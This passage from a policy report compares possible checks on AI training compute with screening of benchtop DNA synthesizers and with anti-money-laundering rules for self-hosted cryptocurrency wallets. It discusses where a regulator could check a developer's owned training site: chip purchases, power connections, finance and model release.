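| At sale | Makers verify buyers if they want to sell to federal grantees | Sanctions and known plans for illegal export only | A license or an exemption, and questions about a data center's own customers |
| In use | New certified machines refuse unauthorized jobs | None | A license to give covered companies access above the threshold, but no check of individual jobs |
| At resale | HHS asks makers to track transfers | Sanctions and known plans for illegal export only | Reexport controls |

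Checking each job when the synthesizer is used makes the other two checks less important. A synthesizer that blocks dangerous jobs does so for a thief or a second-hand buyer as well as for the original customer, provided that nobody has disabled the check. Without this check, even a maker that tracks its machines perfectly knows only who has them.

Accelerators have no check in use, and neither a chip registry nor a location check would supply one.

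### How far the work has moved into laboratories

Benchtop synthesizers have not replaced DNA companies. In 2023, Sarah Carter, Jaime Yassif and Christopher Isaac reported for NTI that the devices then on sale made strands of up to about 200 nucleotides. The experts they interviewed expected machines that could make strands of several thousand within two to five years, or by 2028 at the latest. Institute for Progress' *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* also describes much greater capability as a future possibility, which could come from new enzyme-based chemistry and better automation. Most laboratories probably still order longer sequences from a company.

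Laboratories have ordinary reasons to buy a DNA synthesizer. SelectScience's *DNA Script expands on-demand DNA synthesis in India* presents speed as the main attraction of DNA Script's machine. Reliable access to capacity similarly attracts AI developers to their own sites. DNA Script sells in India through a distributor, so it may never deal with the laboratory directly. Foreign resellers created the same difficulty for the 2024 cloud proposal.

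No public register of synthesizers appears to exist, so nobody outside the industry knows how many are in use. This makes it hard to judge how much the exemption for older machines matters. If most of the older machines can make only short strands, the exemption may do little harm at first, but it would become harmful if laboratories bought many better machines before October 2027.

HHS addressed makers of DNA synthesis machines fairly early, while the machines were still limited. By contrast, the US cloud proposal of January 2024 placed no duties on companies that sell accelerators, even though Google and Meta were already training models on their own accelerators.

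### Reagents and what an accelerator needs

The owner of a synthesizer has to keep buying reagents to run it. HHS recommends that makers sell proprietary reagents only to legitimate customers, even if nobody screened those customers when they obtained the machine. A laboratory that bought a used synthesizer without telling the maker would therefore have to identify itself to buy these reagents. The Institute for Progress wants a standard process for screening these sales.

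Reagent sales show the maker of a DNA synthesizer roughly how much DNA a laboratory produces, but not which sequences. The maker also loses the control those sales give it if the machine can use chemicals from other companies.

Few companies sell either synthesizers or accelerators for frontier training, which makes a check at sale practical for both. But a developer buys an accelerator once, and the chip doesn't consume anything that only its maker can supply. It does need software, repairs and electricity, and each gives somebody a continuing relationship with the owner:

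- **Software.** A maker can withhold updates, but a program that already works will usually go on working.
- **Repairs.** If 5 percent of a developer's chips failed each year and the maker refused to replace them, 86 percent would still work after three years.
- **Electricity.** A data center stops immediately without it. The supplier is usually a utility with no connection to the chip maker, though, and some developers generate their own.

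A chip maker has more influence over a developer's next purchase. Frontier developers expand so quickly that they would soon fall behind their competitors if it refused to sell them new chips. Nvidia's limits on companies that rent mostly to Chinese customers work this way. But refusing new sales wouldn't stop a training run on machines the developer already has, whereas a laboratory that can't buy reagents has to stop making DNA when its stock runs out.

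Researchers have suggested building an artificial version of this dependence into accelerators. After a certain amount of computing, each chip would need a new digital license from its maker or a regulator. Developers would have good reason to object, because a fault in the licensing system or an attack on it could shut down billions of dollars of equipment at once.

### Where the comparison fails

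DNA synthesizers and AI training hardware differ most in what a check during use could examine. A DNA sequence describes the finished product, so a screening system can compare the sequence with known dangers before anyone makes the DNA. The code and data for a training run don't reliably show what the finished model will be able to do, so developers find out by testing the model during and after training.

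DNA screening is losing some of this advantage. Gammack warns that AI can redesign a sequence to keep a dangerous function while no longer resembling anything in a database. Screening systems will then have to predict what a sequence does, which is closer to the problem of judging an AI model, although they would still have a complete design to examine.

A synthesizer also carries out a whole job by itself, whereas a frontier training run is spread over tens of thousands of chips. If 60,000 chips equally shared a run of 10²⁶ operations, each would perform about 1.7 × 10²¹, no more than any other busy chip of that type would in the same time. A check limited to one chip's work could not detect that the chip was part of a very large run. The check would have to cover the whole cluster, probably through its network or the software that assigns jobs, and the developer controls both at its own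 site.

Privacy is easier to protect in DNA screening than in checks on AI training. The Institute for Progress argues that cryptography can let a central service screen sequences securely, even for machines that are not connected to a network. Proofs about training runs that protect privacy in the same way depend on confidential computing, which is not yet ready for this purpose.

In other respects, regulators have an easier task with accelerators than with synthesizers. A frontier cluster is too large to hide easily, so a regulator can often find its owner without the seller's help. A synthesizer fits in an ordinary room, and the maker's sales records may be the only practical way to find its owner. Missing even a few synthesizers is serious, because a single one could be enough to cause harm.

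Identity checks, however, are more useful for DNA orders than for chip sales to OpenAI or Meta, because a chip maker already knows who those companies are. Esvelt hopes that screening will make it harder for a skilled individual acting alone to obtain dangerous sequences. The authorities may not know of such a person, but asking for an institution and a legitimate purpose could well stop them.

The funding condition in NSTM-6 would not transfer well to AI either, because many biology laboratories depend on federal grants, while frontier AI developers raise money from investors and customers. Hopkins recommends using federal procurement to spread DNA screening, and that might work better for AI because some developers want government contracts. A developer could still turn down those contracts, which are small compared with what the leading companies spend on computing.

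Exempting existing machines would weaken a rule less in AI than in DNA synthesis. A synthesizer may remain useful for many years, and making a dangerous sequence doesn't require the newest machine. AI developers replace and add accelerators quickly, so a rule that covered only new ones could cover most frontier computing within a few years.

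## Anti-money-laundering checks and cryptocurrency held without an intermediary

The US cloud proposal of January 2024 took its customer identification program from banking. Cryptocurrency tests that model because people can hold it themselves and send it to a stranger abroad without opening an account. Regulators have mostly left these holders alone and required companies to check money entering or leaving the accounts they provide. A developer that trains on its own machines is in a similar position to someone who holds their own coins, so this experience is useful evidence of what outside checks could achieve at an owned site.

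### What exchanges must collect

A cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin consists of entries on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain and anyone can read. The ledger lists addresses instead of names. Anyone who has an address's private key, a long secret number, can spend the cryptocurrency at that address. Many people let an exchange, a company that trades ordinary money for cryptocurrency, hold their keys.

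In the EU, cryptocurrency exchanges have much the same duties as banks, including customer checks, monitoring, reporting, and extra controls on risky transfers (Transparency International EU, 2026). They must also follow the Travel Rule, which requires the sending company to pass on information about both the payer and the recipient. For the payer, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1113* (2023) requires a name, account number and ledger address, along with either a home address and official document numbers or a date and place of birth. The sending exchange verifies the payer, and the receiving exchange verifies the recipient.

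A self-hosted or "unhosted" wallet is software or a small device that lets users keep their own keys. If the payer and the recipient both use one, no company handles the transfer, so investigators have no company they can ask or compel to identify the people involved. The Financial Action Task Force's *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) explains that the task force's rules generally apply to intermediaries and not to individuals.

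Suppose a customer of a Paris exchange withdraws €5,000 in cryptocurrency to her own wallet. The exchange must record the transfer and check that she controls the wallet. She then sends the money to a friend's wallet, and the friend sends it to a third person. EU law requires no checks on either transfer. When the third person deposits the money at a Berlin exchange, that exchange must identify them and check that they control the wallet it came from. Between them, the two exchanges know the first and last holders but not the friend. An investigator could still see on the ledger that the money had passed through another wallet.

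### How governments responded

In December 2020, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, proposed rules for self-hosted wallets. Banks and money services businesses, including exchanges, would have had to file reports, keep records and verify their customers' identities, according to the U.S. Treasury Department's *The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network Proposes Rule* (2020). According to FinCEN's *Requirements for Certain Transactions Involving Convertible Virtual Currency or Digital Assets* (2021), the reporting threshold would have been $10,000, and smaller transfers on the same day could add up to it. US banks report cash transactions at the same threshold.

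The proposal never took effect. FinCEN reopened the comment period in January 2021 and then extended it. The Treasury's regulatory agenda listed the rule as withdrawn on 12 April 2024, according to CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile* (2026). The withdrawal appeared in the Federal Register that August (Unchained's *U.S. Treasury Withdraws Proposed Reporting Requirements for Unhosted Wallets*). US exchanges must still identify their own customers and report suspicious activity.

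FATF leaves more of the choice to governments. In its guidance, it asks exchanges to collect details of both parties even when one uses a self-hosted wallet. Some countries or companies also limit the size of these transfers or verify who owns the wallet, and some regulators refuse to license platforms that allow such transfers. Companies that only make hardware wallets have no duties under FATF's standards, whereas the US government asks makers of DNA synthesizers to screen their buyers. One likely reason is that a hardware wallet does little more than store a key and sign transfers, which free software can also do.

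The EU has gone further than the United States, but its final regulation is less strict than one earlier draft. Coinbase, a large American exchange, objected that the draft would have made exchanges verify information about wallet users who were not their customers (Blockworks' *EU to Vote on Revised Regulation Targeting Crypto Transfers*). The final text generally requires exchanges only to collect that information. It also excludes cloud companies and software developers that merely provide infrastructure for crypto transfers.

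| Measure | Threshold for self-hosted wallets | Who has the duty | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal of 2020 | Reports above $10,000; records above $3,000 | Banks and money services businesses | Withdrawn in 2024 |
| FATF standards and guidance | Countries decide on extra checks and limits | Exchanges and similar companies | In use, with uneven enforcement |
| EU Regulation 2023/1113 | Information for any amount; ownership check above €1,000 | Exchanges and similar companies | Has applied since 30 December 2024 |
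| EU tax reporting (DAC8) | Covers withdrawals to self-hosted wallets | Crypto platforms | Data collection since 1 January 2026; first reports due in 2027 |

The European Commission was due to assess by 1 July 2026 whether transfers involving self-hosted wallets needed further restrictions. The transition period for unlicensed crypto companies ended on the same day. Ireland's central bank told those companies' customers to move their holdings to a licensed company or a self-hosted wallet, according to Walkers' *EU CryptoReg Roundup July 2026* (2026). The central bank evidently considered self-hosting an acceptable alternative to an unlicensed company.

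### Do the checks work?

Checks at exchanges can help uncover crime when criminals need ordinary money. In one Indian case that FATF describes, an exchange noticed customers in Southeast Asia who repeatedly deposited a dollar-linked cryptocurrency, sold it at once and withdrew rupees. The exchange reached 21 of them and passed its findings to the authorities, who concluded that workers in scam centers were sending their wages home. Location data showed 241 users in or near scam compounds in Cambodia, including some compounds that investigators hadn't known about.

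Chainalysis, which sells blockchain-tracing software, estimated that mainstream exchanges received just under half of the funds sent from illicit addresses in 2022. The true share of criminal money that passes through exchanges is uncertain, because the estimate covers only addresses that Chainalysis had identified as illicit, and some of the remaining money may have reached an exchange later. If the estimate is roughly right, exchanges have many opportunities to detect criminal money, but many criminals use them despite their checks.

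FATF cites a newer Chainalysis estimate of $154 billion in illicit transactions in 2025. Stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value, accounted for 84 percent of that total. The estimate doesn't show how much of this money passed through exchanges. FATF has also tried to measure transfers between self-hosted wallets but couldn't give definitive figures because data from different companies varied too much.

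Governments have made more progress writing rules than enforcing them. In its July review, FATF (2026) reports that 91 of the 109 jurisdictions that answered the question had passed Travel Rule laws, but 55 of those 91 had not yet taken supervisory or enforcement action specifically on the rule. Broader supervision is more common. Of the 95 jurisdictions that required crypto companies to register or get a license, 77 had inspected companies and 67 had taken enforcement or administrative action. Governments reported these figures themselves, and FATF did not verify them.

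Authorities can at least punish an intermediary. In November 2023, Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, pleaded guilty in the United States to charges that included breaking anti-money-laundering law and agreed to pay about $4.3 billion.

Recovering stolen money is much harder. North Korean hackers stole $1.46 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025 and moved it through more than 125,000 wallets. By June, authorities had recovered only 3.8 percent, or about $55 million, according to Comsure's *FATF urges more decisive global action to address illicit finance risks*.

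Criminals have also adapted to controls. Many stablecoin issuers can freeze their tokens even in a self-hosted wallet, and one issuer froze more than $29 million belonging to the Cambodian financial group Huione. Authorities found that the group had laundered at least $4 billion, so the frozen amount was less than 1 percent of that. After the freeze, Huione launched its own stablecoin, which it advertised as impossible to freeze.

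Other users avoid the exit check by never exchanging their cryptocurrency for ordinary money. North Korean organizations have used stablecoins in deals for military equipment and for copper, which is used in munitions. An exchange can't report such a deal if neither party uses one. FATF says data on these purchases are limited, but if more sellers accept stablecoins directly, checks at exchanges will become less useful.

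### Privacy and less regulated services

Unchained reports that Coin Center, a cryptocurrency think tank, called the US proposal "a form of warrantless search and seizure of private financial records". The Open Dialogue Foundation (2024), a campaign group, argues that EU restrictions on self-hosted wallets limit financial freedom. The privacy objection is stronger for cryptocurrency than for bank accounts because the ledger is public. Once an exchange connects a name to an address, anyone with that information can see every payment the address has made or will make. This concern hardly applies to a company that runs a gigawatt data center, and such a company would worry more about trade secrets.

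FinCEN's proposal in the US placed the reporting duty on banks and money services businesses. The Digital Chamber, an industry lobby group, claims instead that the proposal required wallet users to report on the people they dealt with, which the group considers technically impossible in most cases. The practical objection has some merit, because an exchange would have depended on its customer for the other person's details and might have had no way to check them.

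Strict checks can also send customers elsewhere. FATF found that some offshore exchanges use weaker identity checks and lower prices to attract customers, and even advise them to disguise their location. Some of these exchanges open accounts at licensed exchanges by posing as ordinary customers. A foreign reseller could hide a cloud's real users in much the same way. Evasion also happens within the EU, according to a Regulation Tomorrow summary of a 2025 European Banking Authority report.

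FATF doesn't show how many customers moved because of the rules, since people also choose offshore exchanges for their prices or products. It has mainly responded by extending the rules to those exchanges. Of 114 jurisdictions, 39 require a license or registration from local companies and from some foreign companies that serve their residents. A cloud rule could similarly apply based on where the customer is instead of where the provider is, but it wouldn't cover a developer that trains in its own building, because that developer isn't buying a cloud service.

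### Where a regulator could check an owned training site

An owned training site still depends on outsiders, and a regulator could place a duty on each of them. The site needs chips, electricity and money from outside, and if the developer wants to sell the finished model, the model or its answers have to leave the site.

| Crossing point | Who could check | What they could report | How a developer could avoid the check |
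|---|---|---|---|
| Chip purchase | Chip maker or server supplier | Buyer, quantity and delivery address | Buy used chips or purchase through another company |
| Power connection | Utility or grid operator | Site, owner and maximum power | Generate its own electricity |
| Finance | Bank, investor or leasing company | Borrower, budget and construction schedule | Pay from its own profits |
| Model release | Cloud marketplace, app store or regulator | Test results and the intended use | Keep the model for internal use |

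The chip purchase is the closest equivalent to a deposit at an exchange, and it is easier to monitor. A cryptocurrency user can divide €10,000 into ten transfers of €1,000 to stay below the threshold for an ownership check, although the exchange should notice the pattern. A developer could hardly split an order for 100,000 accelerators in the same way. A check at purchase would also come months before training begins.

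Finance is a promising place to check because banks already have to identify their customers. A bank that lends billions for a data center will also know the site, the budget and the main tenant. A regulator could ask lenders to report loans for data centers above a certain size, without creating a new screening system. But Google and Meta can pay for much of their construction from profits, so a regulator would learn more from these reports about OpenAI and Anthropic, which depend more on outside money.

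Releasing a model is the closest equivalent to cashing out. A rule could require safety tests before a developer sells access, and a cloud company that offers the model could ask for proof of those tests. This is the only one of the four points where an outsider could examine the model itself. But the check would come after training, and it would miss a model the developer used only for its own research. Such a model could be valuable without leaving the company, just as stablecoins can pay for weapons without being exchanged for dollars.

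A check at release also can't control what happens to a model once anyone can download it. FATF warns that criminals may run open-weight models on their own GPUs to avoid the safeguards of commercial AI services. Even if the developer had passed every check before publishing the model, no company would be able to check the people using it afterwards.

### Compute has no public ledger

Checks at exchanges work as well as they do partly because blockchains record transfers made outside them. Once an exchange identifies a customer, investigators can follow that customer's address back through years of transfers and set alerts for new ones. The record is incomplete because transfers between two customers of the same exchange usually appear only in the exchange's own books. Criminals also make tracing harder by moving money between blockchains.

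Nothing similar exists for training runs. A regulator could not use a two-year-old purchase record or an electricity bill to determine which models a developer had trained since. The best evidence would be the developer's own logs, which it might have deleted.

A training site is much easier to find and stop than stolen cryptocurrency. The Bybit hackers could send money to a new wallet in seconds, but a developer would need months to move a large data center. If a regulator discovered an unreported cluster late, the machines would probably still be there, and the regulator could inspect them or order the developer to stop. The regulator would need legal power over the developer itself, because the seller, the utility and the lender don't control the training run.
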